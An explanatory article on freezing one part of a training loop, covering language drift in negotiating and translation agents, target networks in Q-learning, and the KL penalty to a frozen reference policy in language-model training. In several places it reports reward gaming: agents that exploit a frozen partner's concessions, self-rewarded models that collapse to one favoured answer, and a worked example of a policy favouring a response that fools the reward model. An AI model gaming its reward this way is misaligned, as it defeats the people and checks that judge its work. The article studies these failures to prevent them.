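# Freezing One Part of a Training Loop to Prevent Co-adaptation

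## Two learned parts in one training loop, and what freezing one does

Many machine-learning systems contain two learned parts that train in the same loop. One part acts or writes, and the other replies to it, scores it or supplies its targets. When both change, each adjusts to the other. Researchers call this co-adaptation, and it can produce two parts that agree with each other but do the real task no better than before. To prevent this, designers often freeze one part, which means keeping its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) unchanged while the other part learns. They may freeze the weights permanently or only until a scheduled copy replaces them. Designers use freezing in game-playing programs, image recognition and several stages of chatbot training. The drawback is that training can't correct the frozen part's errors while it is frozen.

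### Negotiating agents and language drift

Lewis, Yarats and colleagues at Facebook AI Research and Georgia Tech set out to build programs that could haggle in plain English (*Deal or No Deal?*, 2017). They paid online workers to divide small pools of books, hats and balls by text chat. Each negotiator had a private list of item values, under which the whole pool was worth 10 points, and both scored zero if they failed to agree. The researchers then trained a neural network to imitate the resulting 5,808 dialogues.

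The imitator wrote fluent English but gave in too easily when bargaining. So the group turned to reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Agent A negotiated with agent B over 4,086 simulated conversations, and A's reward was the points it won. Both agents started as the imitator, but only A learned. Lewis and colleagues kept B fixed because they found that updating both "led to divergence from human language", though they give no figures for those runs. The points depend on who gets the hats, so any string of words will do if both networks read it the same way. Keeping B fixed prevents the two from drifting into a language of their own, because B's English stays human-like. As a second safeguard, the group updated A once on the human dialogues after every four reinforcement updates.

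Reinforcement learning raised A's average score against the frozen partner, B, from 5.4 points to 7.1. Against people, it lowered the average from 4.7 to 4.3 and the share of conversations that ended in a deal from 76.5% to 67.3%. Agents trained this way often rephrased the same demand turn after turn, which worked better on B than on humans, who often preferred zero points to giving in. Freezing B had kept the messages in English, but it had also preserved B's readiness to concede, which A learned to exploit. A version that also simulated the rest of the conversation before each message outscored its human partners, 4.6 to 4.2, but closed a deal only 57.2% of the time.

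In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) measured what happens when both agents learn. One agent translated French photo captions into English, and a second translated that English into German. The reward depended only on the German. Both languages were scored with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. Joint training raised the German score from 16.30 to 24.51 but lowered the English score from 27.18 to 12.38. In 15 of the 35 captions where "child" was the right word, one model wrote "punk" instead, and its partner still produced the correct German word, *Kind*.

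With the first agent frozen, its English could not change, and the German score reached 22.37. Compared with freezing, joint training had therefore raised the German score by about two points and lowered the English score by fifteen. Lee and colleagues got a better result than freezing by letting both agents learn and adding two pretrained models to the reward, one that scored the fluency of the English and one that checked it against the photo. The German score then reached 27.86, and the English score stayed at 26.24.

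Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, saw the same pattern in their own version of the game. Freezing the first agent gained 5.3 points of German, while training both agents gained 11.32 but lost 10.2 points of English. Their remedy freezes neither agent permanently. A copy of the first agent trains briefly with its partner and then produces a set of translations. The original learns to imitate these for a limited number of steps, which tends to filter out the irregular language the copy picked up. The cycle then repeats with a new copy. With this method, German rose by 12.6 points and the English held steady. When Lu and colleagues switched to ordinary joint training partway through, the English began to fall sharply while the German kept improving, so the pressure towards a private code had been present throughout. In a follow-up,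 *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning*, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) reported that the method leaves agents with a poorer fit to human-written text, and that its main rival, which mixes in ordinary training on human text, can collapse late in a run, and they combined the two methods.

### The basic terms

A policy is the model being trained to act or write responses, as agent A was. For language models, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) defines it as a probability distribution over possible completions of a prompt. A reward model is a network trained to predict which responses people, or some other source of labels, prefer. In textbook reinforcement learning, the reward is instead a fixed part of the environment, such as a point a thermostat earns for keeping the room near 70°F. Lambert notes that a learned reward gives designers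 more flexibility and control but adds complexity. It also gives the loop a second part that can be wrong or can change.

Probes and monitors can also be the second learned part, and both matter for AI safety. A probe is a small classifier that detects a concept from a network's activations, the intermediate numbers the network computes while producing its output. A monitor is a model or classifier that flags unwanted behaviour in another model.

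Training changes all of these using gradients. The loss is a number that measures how far an output is from its target. For each weight, the gradient gives the direction and rate at which the loss would change if that weight were adjusted slightly. According to the documentation of PyTorch, a widely used software library, the optimiser then adjusts each weight by its stored gradient.

A model drifts when its outputs or activations move away from the region where a fixed part was accurate. An English reader who knows what "punk" means is one such fixed part, and the French-to-English agent's outputs drifted away from the English that this reader interprets accurately.

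Co-adaptation is not always harmful. In the translation game, the second agent should get used to the first one's phrasing, and the first should drop phrasings that the second misreads. This is fine if the German improves and the English doesn't get worse. Co-adaptation is degenerate when the two parts agree more with each other without getting closer to the real goal.

In *A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) study nearly the simplest possible case. One network encodes an image, another encodes its label, and training reduces the squared distance between the two codes. If both networks output the same constant for every input, the loss is zero, but the codes no longer distinguish a 3 from a 7. Fixed label codes rule out this solution. When the label codes were learned, in runs on handwritten digits, accuracy rose quickly and then declined while the loss kept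 falling. They trace the decline to the small share of examples that the networks cannot classify consistently, and find that the model does not collapse when the data are perfectly classifiable.

A single language model can co-adapt with itself when it both produces the answers and grades them. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues had a model write 32 solutions to each mathematics problem, took the most common answer as correct, and rewarded the solutions that agreed with it. On their hardest training set, accuracy on held-out tests at first rose as fast as it did with a real answer key. It peaked after 400 to 600 training steps, then collapsed as the self-assigned reward rose sharply. By the end, the model was writing near-random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. *Co-rewarding* (2025) includes a case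 in which the model reasons correctly but still submits "0", because "0" is the most common answer and so earns the reward.

It is still unclear how general the collapse is. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that a majority-vote reward drives the probability of the model's favoured answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is true. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), every model tested on self-generated rewards failed under long training except one specialised in mathematics, which held up when the reward came from voting but not when it came from the model's own confidence. Label-free training does produce real early gains, however, and *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) describes the question of when it works as unsettled.

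### A worked example

An example with two numbers reproduces most of this. Suppose the true answer is 10, a scorer estimates it as m = 8, and a policy outputs a = 0. The loss is the squared gap between the estimate and the output, (a − m)², and gradient descent updates both numbers at the same learning rate.

The gradient for a is 2(a − m), and the gradient for m is the same quantity with the opposite sign. Every step therefore moves the two towards each other by equal amounts, and their sum stays at 8. With a step size of 0.1, the first update takes a to 1.6 and m to 6.4, the second takes them to 2.56 and 5.44, and they eventually meet at 4, where the loss is zero. The policy's error has fallen from 10 to 6, but the scorer's error has risen from 2 to 6.

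With m frozen, only the policy moves. It stops at 8, which is closer to the truth than before, but further training on this loss will not remove the remaining 2-point error.

The third arrangement leaves m trainable but also trains it on true labels, by adding (m − 10)² to its loss. The two values then stop changing only when both equal 10.

| What moves | Policy ends at | Scorer ends at | Final gap | Policy's error |
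|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy and scorer, on the gap alone | 4 | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| Policy only; scorer frozen | 8 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Both, with the scorer also learning from true labels | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The final gap is zero in every row, so an engineer who measured only the agreement between the two parts could not tell the good outcome from the bad ones. Telling them apart requires a check from outside the loop, such as the English references in the translation game.

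The loop doesn't need many labels. Even if the label term has only a hundredth of the other term's weight in the loss, the two numbers first meet near 4 and then slowly rise to 10 together. The labels do need to be correct, because with labels of 9 both parts would settle at 9. They also need to come from an independent label source, one that neither part can influence. If m learned from labels that a supplied, the result in the third row would be the same as in the first.

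### Four things a designer can hold fixed

People use "freezing" loosely to mean holding fixed a part's weights, the gradient path through it, the data it learned from, or the time between its updates, and these have different effects.

Freezing in the strict sense, the second row of the table, means fixing a part's weights. Gradients can still pass through the frozen part to other parts of the loop. PyTorch has a switch for freezing part of a model, but an operation still carries a gradient if at least one of its inputs is trainable. When a frozen scorer takes a policy's output as input, the optimiser can therefore use the gradient through the scorer to adjust each of the policy's weights towards a better score. Designers who train against frozen readers of activations rely on this.

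Detaching, or stop-gradient, blocks the gradient path by treating a value as a constant when the software computes the gradients of one particular loss. According to PyTorch's *torch.Tensor.detach*, the result is cut off from the graph along which gradients travel. Any other loss that reaches the weights of the network that computed the value will still change them. In the toy example, if we split the loss into two halves, we can detach m in the first half, so that it changes only a, and detach a in the second, so that it changes only m. Each half then treats its target as a constant, but a and m still move towards each other. The gradients point the same way as before at half the size, so the two numbers meet at 4 again, a little later.

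*Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning* (Chen and He, 2020) shows the same arithmetic with real images. Its method, SimSiam, makes two altered versions of a photo, passes both through one encoder network, and trains the outputs to match. A small extra network, the predictor, sits on one side of the comparison, and the other side is detached. The loss has two terms, with the two versions swapping sides between them. In each term, the encoder gets a gradient only through the predictor's side. Because both sides use the same encoder, the detached target is treated as constant when the gradient is computed but changes with every update.

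The method still reached 67.7% accuracy on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Without detaching, the outputs collapsed to a constant and accuracy fell to 0.1%, which is chance. Accuracy was also 0.1% with detaching but no predictor, because the two halves add up to the original gradient. When Chen and He froze the predictor at its random starting weights, accuracy was 1.5%, because training never converged. Freezing the wrong part can therefore be about as harmful as freezing nothing. Detaching can prevent collapse by changing the direction of the updates, but every part of the system keeps changing. Yao and colleagues reach the same view from theory, but caution that rare collapses remain possible over long runs.

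A designer can also freeze the data and keep updating the weights. Shafayat and colleagues did this to repair their self-training model. Before training, they had the starting model vote on every problem and stored the winning answers, then trained against those instead of fresh votes. Training became stable, and performance was about as good as the original method's. The stored answers keep the starting model's mistakes, much as the frozen scorer kept its 8, but the policy can no longer improve its reward by changing which answers count as correct. The same choice applies to reward models. One retrained on the same human comparisons behaves much as it did before, while one retrained on the policy's current outputs changes along with the policy. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) analyses this loop as a game between the policy and the reward model.

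The timing of updates also matters. If the scorer in the toy example takes one small step for every ten of the policy's, the two meet near 7.3 instead of 4. At one step per hundred, they meet near 7.9. Permanent freezing is the extreme case. In practice, an intermediate interval between updates tends to work best. When Lu and colleagues varied how long the copied agent trained before the original imitated it, short periods kept interrupting the learning, and long ones produced a teacher that had already drifted. *JoMoHa* (2026) trains two language models together. One writes the harness, which is the working set-up under which the other, the solver, performs its tasks. Poor harnesses and a weakening solver can make each other worse, and one of the method's countermeasures is to update the two models on different schedules. The oldest widely used version of the idea comes from value learning,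 where a lagged copy of a network stays fixed between refreshes.

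## Target networks in value learning

Value learning trains a network to predict how much reward each action will lead to, and the agent then picks the action with the highest prediction. The prediction Q(s, a) covers taking action a in state s and acting well from then on. Rewards count for less the later they arrive: each further step multiplies them by γ (gamma), the discount factor, which is a little below 1. A program could learn these totals by playing every game to the end and adding up the points, but single games are long and their totals vary a lot. Most methods learn from single moves instead. After a move that earned reward r and led to state s′, the target for Q(s, a) is

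r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′.

Researchers call this bootstrapping, because part of the target is a prediction by the same network that is training. Suppose a move earns 1 point, the network predicts a value of 5 for the best next action, and γ is 0.9. The target is then 5.5. If the network currently predicts 4 for the move, training raises that prediction. But the network uses the same weights for every state, and successive screens of a video game look nearly alike, so the update also raises the prediction for the next state, perhaps to 5.2, which moves the target to 5.68. The prediction and its target are the two parts that shape each other, and one set of weights produces both.

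Ordinary Q-learning already detaches the target, but the target still moves, because the next update computes it again from the new weights.

### Hard and soft copies

The deep Q-network (DQN), with which a DeepMind team reached human-level play on Atari games in 2015, keeps two sets of weights. The online network learns, and the target network is an older copy of it that supplies the targets. Lee, Park and Lee (2025), in *Deep Q-Learning with Gradient Target Tracking*, write out the procedure:

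1. The agent plays, mostly choosing the action that the online network rates highest, and stores every move in a large memory called the replay buffer.
2. The program draws a random batch of stored moves.
3. For each move, it computes r + γ max Q(s′, a′) using the target network. If the move ended the game, the target is just r.
4. It adjusts the online network to reduce the squared gap between Q(s, a) and the target. The target network stays as it is.
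5. After a set number of updates, often a few thousand, it copies the online weights into the target network and continues.

Between copies, the online network trains on an ordinary prediction problem with fixed targets. The copying has to continue because a permanently frozen target network would keep passing on its errors. With γ = 0.9, an error of 10 in the frozen prediction for s′ becomes an error of 9 in the target, since the reward part is correct. The game sets the rewards, so they serve the same purpose as the true labels in the earlier toy example. If every state-action pair had its own entry in a table, ten rounds of fitting and copying would reduce the initial error to 35%, and fifty rounds to 0.5%.

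Step 5 is a hard update. Many actor-critic methods, which train a policy (the actor) alongside a value network (the critic), use soft updates. After every step, the target weights move a small fraction τ (tau) of the way towards the online weights:

θ_target ← τ θ_online + (1 − τ) θ_target.

With τ = 0.005, the target network closes half of the gap between it and the online network in about 140 updates. Setting τ to 1 is the same as having no target network, and setting it to 0 freezes the target permanently. Pleiss, Harrison and Schiffer (2026), in *Target-Aligned Reinforcement Learning*, point out that with both kinds of update, slower copying gives steadier but older targets.

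### An example that freezing does not fix

Bootstrapping can fail even in a network with one weight. Suppose the network estimates one state's value as w and another's as 2w. The first state always leads to the second, γ is 0.9, and the training data contain only moves out of the first state. All rewards are zero, so the correct weight is 0. The target for the first state is 0.9 × 2w = 1.8w, which is further from zero than the prediction for any nonzero w. With a step size of 0.1, an update changes w to w + 0.1(1.8w − w) = 1.08w. After 100 updates, w is about 2,200 times its starting value.

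If a frozen copy of w sets the target and w starts at 1, the target stays at 1.8 until w has settled there. The next copy raises the target to 3.24, and w settles there too. w grows 1.8-fold with every copy, and no interval between copies prevents the growth. Freezing only slows it. With a copy every 100 updates, w grows 1.8-fold in the time unfrozen training takes to multiply it by 2,200.

The gap in the data causes the trouble. If the second state ends the game, its target is 0, and training on it would lower 2w and therefore w. With equal training on both states, that decrease is five times as large as the increase from the first state, so w shrinks to zero even without a frozen copy. Researchers call the dangerous combination of bootstrapping, weights shared between states, and off-policy data the deadly triad. Off-policy data cover the states in different proportions from those the current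 policy would produce.

Q-learning itself has the same limit. *Target Network and Truncation Overcome The Deadly Triad in Q-Learning* (2022) shows that a target network makes Q-learning converge on a well-known example by Leemon Baird where it ordinarily diverges. But the features in that example can represent any set of values, so Q-learning can fit the frozen targets exactly. On another example, a target network alone was not enough, and the proposed method also truncates the value estimates.

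### An example that freezing does fix

Freezing can help when some weights learn much faster than others. Take a system with two weights, w = (w₁, w₂), zero rewards and a correct answer of (0, 0). Two matrices describe it, with numbers made up for the arithmetic. The matrix M = diag(1, 0.1) sets how fast each weight approaches a fixed target, so w₁ learns ten times as fast as w₂. The matrix G gives the result of complete fitting: if a frozen copy has weights w, the online weights end at Gw. Here

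G = [[2, −2.9], [1, −1.2]].

Without a frozen copy, an update with step size a changes w to w − aM(I − G)w, where I is the identity matrix. The long-run result depends on the eigenvalues of M(I − G), the factors by which it stretches vectors along certain directions. Small steps shrink w if the eigenvalues are positive. Here, M(I − G) = [[−1, 2.9], [−0.1, 0.22]] has eigenvalues of about −0.10 and −0.68, so w grows at any step size. At a = 0.1, it grows by almost 7% per update.

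When the weights are fitted to convergence against a frozen copy, each round replaces w with Gw. The eigenvalues of G are 0.4 ± 0.58i. Because they are complex, w rotates as it shrinks. Their modulus is 0.71, so over many rounds w shrinks by an average of 29% per round, although a single round can still enlarge it. Starting from (1, 0), the first four rounds give (2, 1), (1.1, 0.8), (−0.12, 0.14) and (−0.65, −0.29), and the tenth gives (−0.05, −0.01).

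The top row of G explains the difference. w₁ moves towards 2w₁ − 2.9w₂, so an increase in w₁ leads to a further increase unless w₂ rises too. In unfrozen training, w₂ learns too slowly to offset this. A frozen copy holds the targets still while w₂ catches up. The interval between copies must be long enough for this, because at a step size of 0.1, w₂ closes only 1% of its gap per update. Training diverges at intervals of 109 updates or fewer and converges at 110 or more.

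Freezing can also break training that works without it. In the one-weight example, suppose the network values the second state at −2w instead of 2w, so the target is −1.8w. Without freezing, each update at step size 0.1 multiplies w by 0.72, and w soon gets close to zero. If the network instead trains to convergence on a frozen copy's target before each refresh, w goes to −1.8w, then to 3.24w, and keeps growing with alternating sign. At step size 0.1, training converges if the copy is refreshed every 11 updates but diverges if it is refreshed every 12.

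The table shows the long-run factor by which the weights grow or shrink per copy, at a step size of 0.1. Training diverges where the factor is above 1.

| Updates between copies | States valued at w and 2w | States valued at w and −2w | Two-weight system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no freezing) | 1.08 | 0.72 | 1.07 |
| 10 | 1.52 | 0.82 | 1.29 |
| 100 | 1.80 | 1.80 | 1.02 |
| 250 | 1.80 | 1.80 | 0.79 |
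| Until fully fitted | 1.80 | 1.80 | 0.71 |

### When freezing helps

A single formula produces every number in the table. Lee (2026), in *Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning*, shows that m updates against a frozen copy multiply the error by

G + (I − aM)^m (I − G).

The error here is the distance from the fixed point of training. At m = 1, the formula gives the unfrozen update. If the step size is below 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue of M, the second term approaches zero as m grows, leaving only G.

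*A Unifying View of Linear Function Approximation in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Greenwald and Parr, 2025) proves exact convergence conditions for a linear value function and a fixed policy, in the usual case where the equations have one solution. Training with a target network converges for all sufficiently long update intervals if and only if every eigenvalue of G has a modulus below 1. Unfrozen training converges at some small step size if and only if every eigenvalue of M(I − G) has a positive real part. A target network therefore makes training converge where it otherwise would not when G meets its condition and M(I − G) does not. When G does not meet its condition, training diverges at long intervals but may still converge at short ones, as it does with the values w and −2w.

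Wu and colleagues show that a longer interval between target updates often makes training more stable, as many researchers had believed, but not always. Unfrozen training can converge where complete fitting diverges, and the reverse can also happen. On their account, unfrozen and frozen training solve the same linear equations and differ only in how they rescale each update. Unfrozen training uses the same step size in every direction, while complete fitting multiplies the update by the inverse of M. In the two-weight example, this speeds up w₂ tenfold, so both weights learn at the same speed.

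Because the equations are the same, the interval affects whether training converges but not what it converges to. If the network can't represent the true values, training converges to an approximation, which a target network does not improve.

The Q-learning target uses the best action, which can change during training, and each choice of actions has its own matrix G. Lee therefore uses the joint spectral radius, the fastest long-run growth that any sequence of these matrices could produce. Convergence is guaranteed if this value is below 1, and a particular run may still converge if it is above 1. If only the fully fitted update passes this test, all sufficiently long intervals are safe. If only the unfrozen update passes, a short interval is the safe choice. An intermediate interval might work even if both updates fail, and might fail the test even if both pass.

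Lee proves similar results for soft updates. If the fully fitted update passes the test, every sufficiently small τ above zero works. At zero, the target never moves and its error never shrinks. In a follow-up, *Geometrically Averaged Hard Target Updates for Linear Q-Learning* (2026), Lee averages over all possible intervals, giving longer ones geometrically smaller weights. A parameter, λ, replaces the interval. Values near 0 behave like unfrozen training and values near 1 like complete fitting, and each end is stable if the corresponding method passes the test.

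These results concern linear functions, but the networks people use in practice are nonlinear. Fellows, Smith and Whiteson (2023) extend the analysis to nonlinear networks in *Why Target Networks Stabilise Temporal Difference Methods*. They call the procedure partially fitted policy evaluation, because the online network takes k steps towards fitting the frozen targets and is then copied to become the new target. In place of fixed matrices, they use Jacobians, which describe how an update changes when each weight changes slightly. In a nonlinear network, these vary with the weights. Without a frozen target, a poorly conditioned Jacobian can make a single update increase the error. Taking more steps between copies reduces the Jacobian's influence.

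The paper's main theorem gives a sufficient number of steps per copy. The paper illustrates it with a step size of 0.1, a fully fitted update that shrinks the error to at most 0.85 of its size, and an unfrozen update that can enlarge the error by a factor of up to 1.5. With those values, the formula gives 28 steps if the flattest direction of the frozen-target loss has a curvature of 1, and 275 if it has a curvature of 0.1. As in the two-weight example, the slowest direction determines the interval between copies.

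The theorem requires the loss to curve upwards in every direction, which may not hold when a large network has redundant weights. Fellows and colleagues propose an extra regularisation term to fix this. Part of the term penalises the gap between the online and target weights. The term is zero when the two sets of weights match, so it does not move the fixed points.

They tested the prediction on a version of Baird's example, in which all rewards are zero and the linear network can represent the correct values. The data cover all states equally, but the policy under evaluation goes to one state and stays there. With a step size of 0.01 and γ = 0.99, training diverged when they copied the weights to the target network after every update. It also diverged, more slowly, with 5 or 10 updates between copies, and it converged with 500 or more.

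Fellows and colleagues also found that target networks bring no lasting gain in stability if the step size decays towards zero, as classical convergence proofs require. In the two-weight example, reducing the step size from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the shortest workable interval between copies from 110 updates to about 1,100, because each update covers a tenth of the distance. If the step size keeps falling while the interval stays the same, the online network eventually fits so little between copies that training behaves as if nothing were frozen. Freezing helps when the step size stays well above zero, as it often does in practice.

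### What stale targets cost

In a lookup table with no random noise, a target network only slows learning. With γ = 0.9 and a step size of 0.1, Lee's formula for this case implies that ten updates reduce the error by 9.6% without freezing and by 6.5% against a frozen copy. Even where freezing is necessary, keeping the same copy for too long wastes updates. The two-weight system converges fastest when the copy is refreshed about every 250 updates, and needs 2.7 times as many updates in total when it is refreshed every 1,000.

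Random rewards and transitions make it harder to choose how often to update the frozen copy, because each target is then a noisy sample. Weissmann, Aach and colleagues (2026) analyse this case for values stored in a lookup table in *The Role of Target Update Frequencies in Q-Learning*. They treat training as two nested loops. The outer loop replaces the frozen copy, and each replacement would multiply the error by γ if the inner loop were exact. The inner loop estimates the new values from samples, and its error falls roughly as the inverse square root of the number of updates between copies.

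Early in training, the estimates are far off, so even a rough inner loop moves them in the right direction. Later, the sampling error of a short inner loop is as large as the remaining error, and progress stops. In tests on a small grid world and on Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task, short intervals between copies sometimes failed entirely, medium ones learned quickly and then levelled off, and long ones learned slowly but succeeded. Copying after every update failed because a large constant step size led to severe overestimates at the start.

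Weissmann and colleagues prove that any constant interval between target network updates is suboptimal. The interval should grow geometrically, in proportion to γ^(−2n/3) after n copies, where γ is the discount factor. At γ = 0.9, this makes each interval about 7% longer than the one before. In the worst case, this saves only a logarithmic factor in the number of samples, but the gain was larger in practice. On the grid world, learning with the growing schedule was initially as fast as with short intervals, and it did not level off. The proof covers only lookup tables and plain gradient descent, so the evidence for deep networks comes from the Lunar Lander runs. Those runs also used plain gradient descent instead of Adam, which DQN implementations commonly use.

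Most practitioners still choose a constant interval by trial and error, and the best one varies widely between tasks. Lee, Park and Lee tried intervals from 1 to 500 updates on Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and 10 worked best. After rough tuning on two other simple control tasks, they used 50 for one and 500 for the other. They also tried training the target network by gradient descent to match the online network, instead of copying it. This method was slightly less sensitive to its settings and performed about as well as DQN on average. It often learned faster at first, but then its performance frequently collapsed. They suspect this happened because the target overshot.

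Pleiss and colleagues keep the ordinary lagged copy and change which stored moves the online network learns from. Their method, TARL, draws twice as many moves as it needs and computes one target from the lagged network and one from the online network for each move. It then trains on the half of the moves where the two targets agree best, still using the lagged target.

The agreement score depends on both the direction and the size of the update. Suppose the current prediction is 4 and the online target is 5. A lagged target of 4.5 gets the full score of 1 because it is in the same direction and requires a smaller change. A lagged target of 6 overshoots and scores 0.5. A lagged target of 3 is in the wrong direction and scores 0.33. The rationale is that the next copy will probably reverse any update that already conflicts with the online network. In DQN runs on four small games, in 97.8%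 of the snapshots taken between copies, the online network was closer to the next target network than the current target network was.

On ten Atari games, TARL raised the peak score in eight, the median gain was 38%, and running time rose by about 3%. The gains varied greatly from game to game, with a 95% confidence interval of 4% to 99%. On six simulated movement tasks with soft updates, TARL learned faster in five, and the average area under the learning curve rose by 10%. The clearest evidence that it deals with staleness is that lengthening the interval tenfold lowered its learning-curve score only from 0.420 to 0.411, while ordinary DQN's score fell by 22.6%, from 0.292 to 0.226.

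Agreement between the online and target networks is limited evidence that their estimates are correct, because the target is an earlier version of the online network and can share its mistakes, as Pleiss and colleagues acknowledge. TARL can filter out moves on which the target has become outdated, but not moves on which both networks are wrong in the same way.

### Learning without a target network

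Target networks brought no benefit in one setting. *Deep Policy Gradient Methods Without Batch Updates, Target Networks, or Replay Buffers* (Vasan, Elsayed and colleagues, 2024) introduces Action Value Gradient (AVG), an actor-critic method for robots that learn on small onboard computers, which can't store a large replay buffer. AVG updates once on each new experience and then discards it. Adding a soft target network didn't improve AVG at any value of τ tested from 0 to 1. Only large values, at which the target network follows the critic closely, did about as well as AVG without one.

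AVG gets its stability from controlling the size of its updates. On the simulated Humanoid task, the bootstrapped targets ranged from −20 to 8,000, and errors on that scale can produce very large gradients. AVG normalises its observations, rescales the activations in the network's last hidden layer to unit length, and divides each prediction error by a running estimate of the typical scale. Combining all three worked best overall.

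AVG's results were often close to those of Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a standard method with a target network and a buffer of a million experiences, and were better on tasks that involved making a simulated dog walk. AVG also learned on a robot arm and a small wheeled robot, where versions of SAC cut down to fit the hardware failed. But AVG needed more experience. Its simulated runs lasted 10 million steps, compared with 1 million for the SAC results that Vasan and colleagues used for comparison. They name low sample efficiency as AVG's main limitation and add that it is sensitive to its settings, which they chose from 300 random configurations.

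The finding does not automatically apply to methods like DQN, because AVG trains on what its current policy has just done and so avoids the off-policy part of the deadly triad. Wu and colleagues prove that, for linear value functions with a fixed policy, unfrozen training on such data is always stable at a small enough step size, but Fellows and colleagues note that nonlinear networks can diverge even then. The normalisation did not reliably make other methods work. When Vasan and colleagues added it to a one-sample version of SAC, that version learned well on only two tasks and failed or diverged on others. A one-sample version of TD3, another standard actor-critic method, learned on none.

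Other methods drop the target network but keep the replay buffer. Lee, Park and Lee describe one from 2019, DeepMellow, which replaces the maximum in the target with a smoother function that limits overestimates. It learned faster without a target network than with one. Pleiss and colleagues list several more such methods, but report that target networks remain standard in value-based learning, including in the strongest algorithms. Current methods can therefore work without target networks, sometimes with no loss in final performance, but they need another source of stability, and AVG also needs much more data.

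Functional regularisation, a method from 2023, computes targets with the online network instead of a frozen target network. It still keeps a frozen copy of the network, refreshed periodically, and adds a loss term that penalises the online network for moving its predictions away from the copy's. Language-model training uses a similar penalty to keep a policy close to a saved reference policy, which some developers also refresh from time to time.

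## The KL penalty to a frozen reference policy

Before developers train a language model on a reward model's scores, they usually save a frozen copy of it, called the reference policy. In most set-ups, this copy is the model produced by instruction tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. Each time the model being trained writes a response, the program checks how likely the reference policy was to write the same text, and it cuts the reward if the model has become much more likely to write it. The size of the cut is based on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Lambert describes this penalty as the most popular safeguard against over-optimising a reward model as of 2026.

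A reference policy is used only to penalise the trained policy for diverging from it, whereas a target network supplies training targets. One purpose of the penalty is to keep the output fluent. Lambert writes that when optimisation goes wrong, a model can repeat text, switch languages, produce strings of special characters, or give mathematical reasoning that is easy to follow but reaches an absurd answer. The reference policy gives most such text a very low probability, so the penalty for writing it is large. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes the other purpose, which is to keep the policy's responses similar to those the reward model learned from, where its errors should be small.

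The KL penalty works only if the reference policy stays frozen between any refreshes. If the program overwrote it with the current policy after every update, the two would always be nearly identical, and the penalty would stay near zero however far both had moved from the starting policy.

### The objective and its estimate

For a prompt x, write π(y|x) for the probability that the policy writes response y, and π_ref(y|x) for the reference policy's probability. Training maximises

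E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where r is the proxy reward and β (beta) sets the price of moving away. The KL term is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's own responses. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. A response that the policy writes 100 times as often as the reference policy would contributes 4.6 nats each time it appears.

Because the penalty is averaged over the trained policy's own outputs, it is large when the policy produces text the reference policy would almost never produce, and small when it stops producing text the reference policy often produces. If the policy drops half of the reference policy's responses, measured by probability, and keeps the rest in proportion, the KL divergence is only log 2, or 0.69 nats.

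No program can sum over every possible response, so training estimates the KL from samples. The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities (tokens are the word fragments a model writes one at a time), so the log-ratio is a sum over tokens:

1. The policy writes a response.
2. Both models process the finished text once.
3. For each token in it, the program takes the policy's log-probability minus the reference policy's.
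4. It adds up these differences, multiplies the total by β and subtracts the result from the reward.

If the policy gives a token probability 0.5 and the reference policy gives it 0.25, the token adds 0.69 to the sum, and it subtracts 0.69 if the probabilities are reversed. The estimate for a single response can therefore be negative, although the true KL cannot. The method requires memory for a second model and an extra pass over every response.

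Where the program puts the estimate also matters. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) shows that subtracting the log-ratio from the reward gives an unbiased estimate of the objective's gradient. Putting the same log-ratio in the loss and differentiating it there has, on average, the same effect as using no penalty. The reference policy's part is constant, so its gradient is zero, and the gradient of log π averages to zero over the policy's own samples because probabilities sum to 1.

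GRPO, a popular algorithm for training language models, uses a different estimate of the KL in its loss. The estimate is correct on average, but its gradient is biased. At each token, the gradient follows the KL with the two policies swapped, KL(π_ref ‖ π), which mainly penalises the policy for giving low probability to tokens the reference policy often produces.

### The best policy under the penalty

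The objective has an exact solution. For one prompt, let

Z = Σ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β), and π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Dividing by Z makes the probabilities π* sum to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. Substituting this for the reward turns the objective into

β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the unique optimum. π* multiplies the reference policy's probability for each response by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. Raising a response's reward by β therefore multiplies its odds by e. A response with zero probability under the reference policy also has zero probability under π*.

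Tang, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm*, point out that at this optimum r(y) − β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) equals β log Z for every response y to a given prompt. Each response's reward minus its penalty is therefore the same, so moving probability from one response to another gains nothing. They train models by reducing the variance of this quantity, which also works on responses generated by another policy.

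### An example with three responses

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. The good one has a reference probability of 0.9, a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 1. The exploit fools the reward model: its reference probability is only 0.001, its proxy reward is 10 and its true reward is 0. The remaining response has probability 0.099 and earns 0 on both. The formula gives these optimal policies:

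| Policy | Good | Exploit | Other | Proxy reward | True reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.900 | 0.001 | 0.099 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0 |
| β = 5 | 0.912 | 0.006 | 0.082 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.008 |
| β = 2 | 0.857 | 0.086 | 0.057 | 1.71 | 0.86 | 0.31 |
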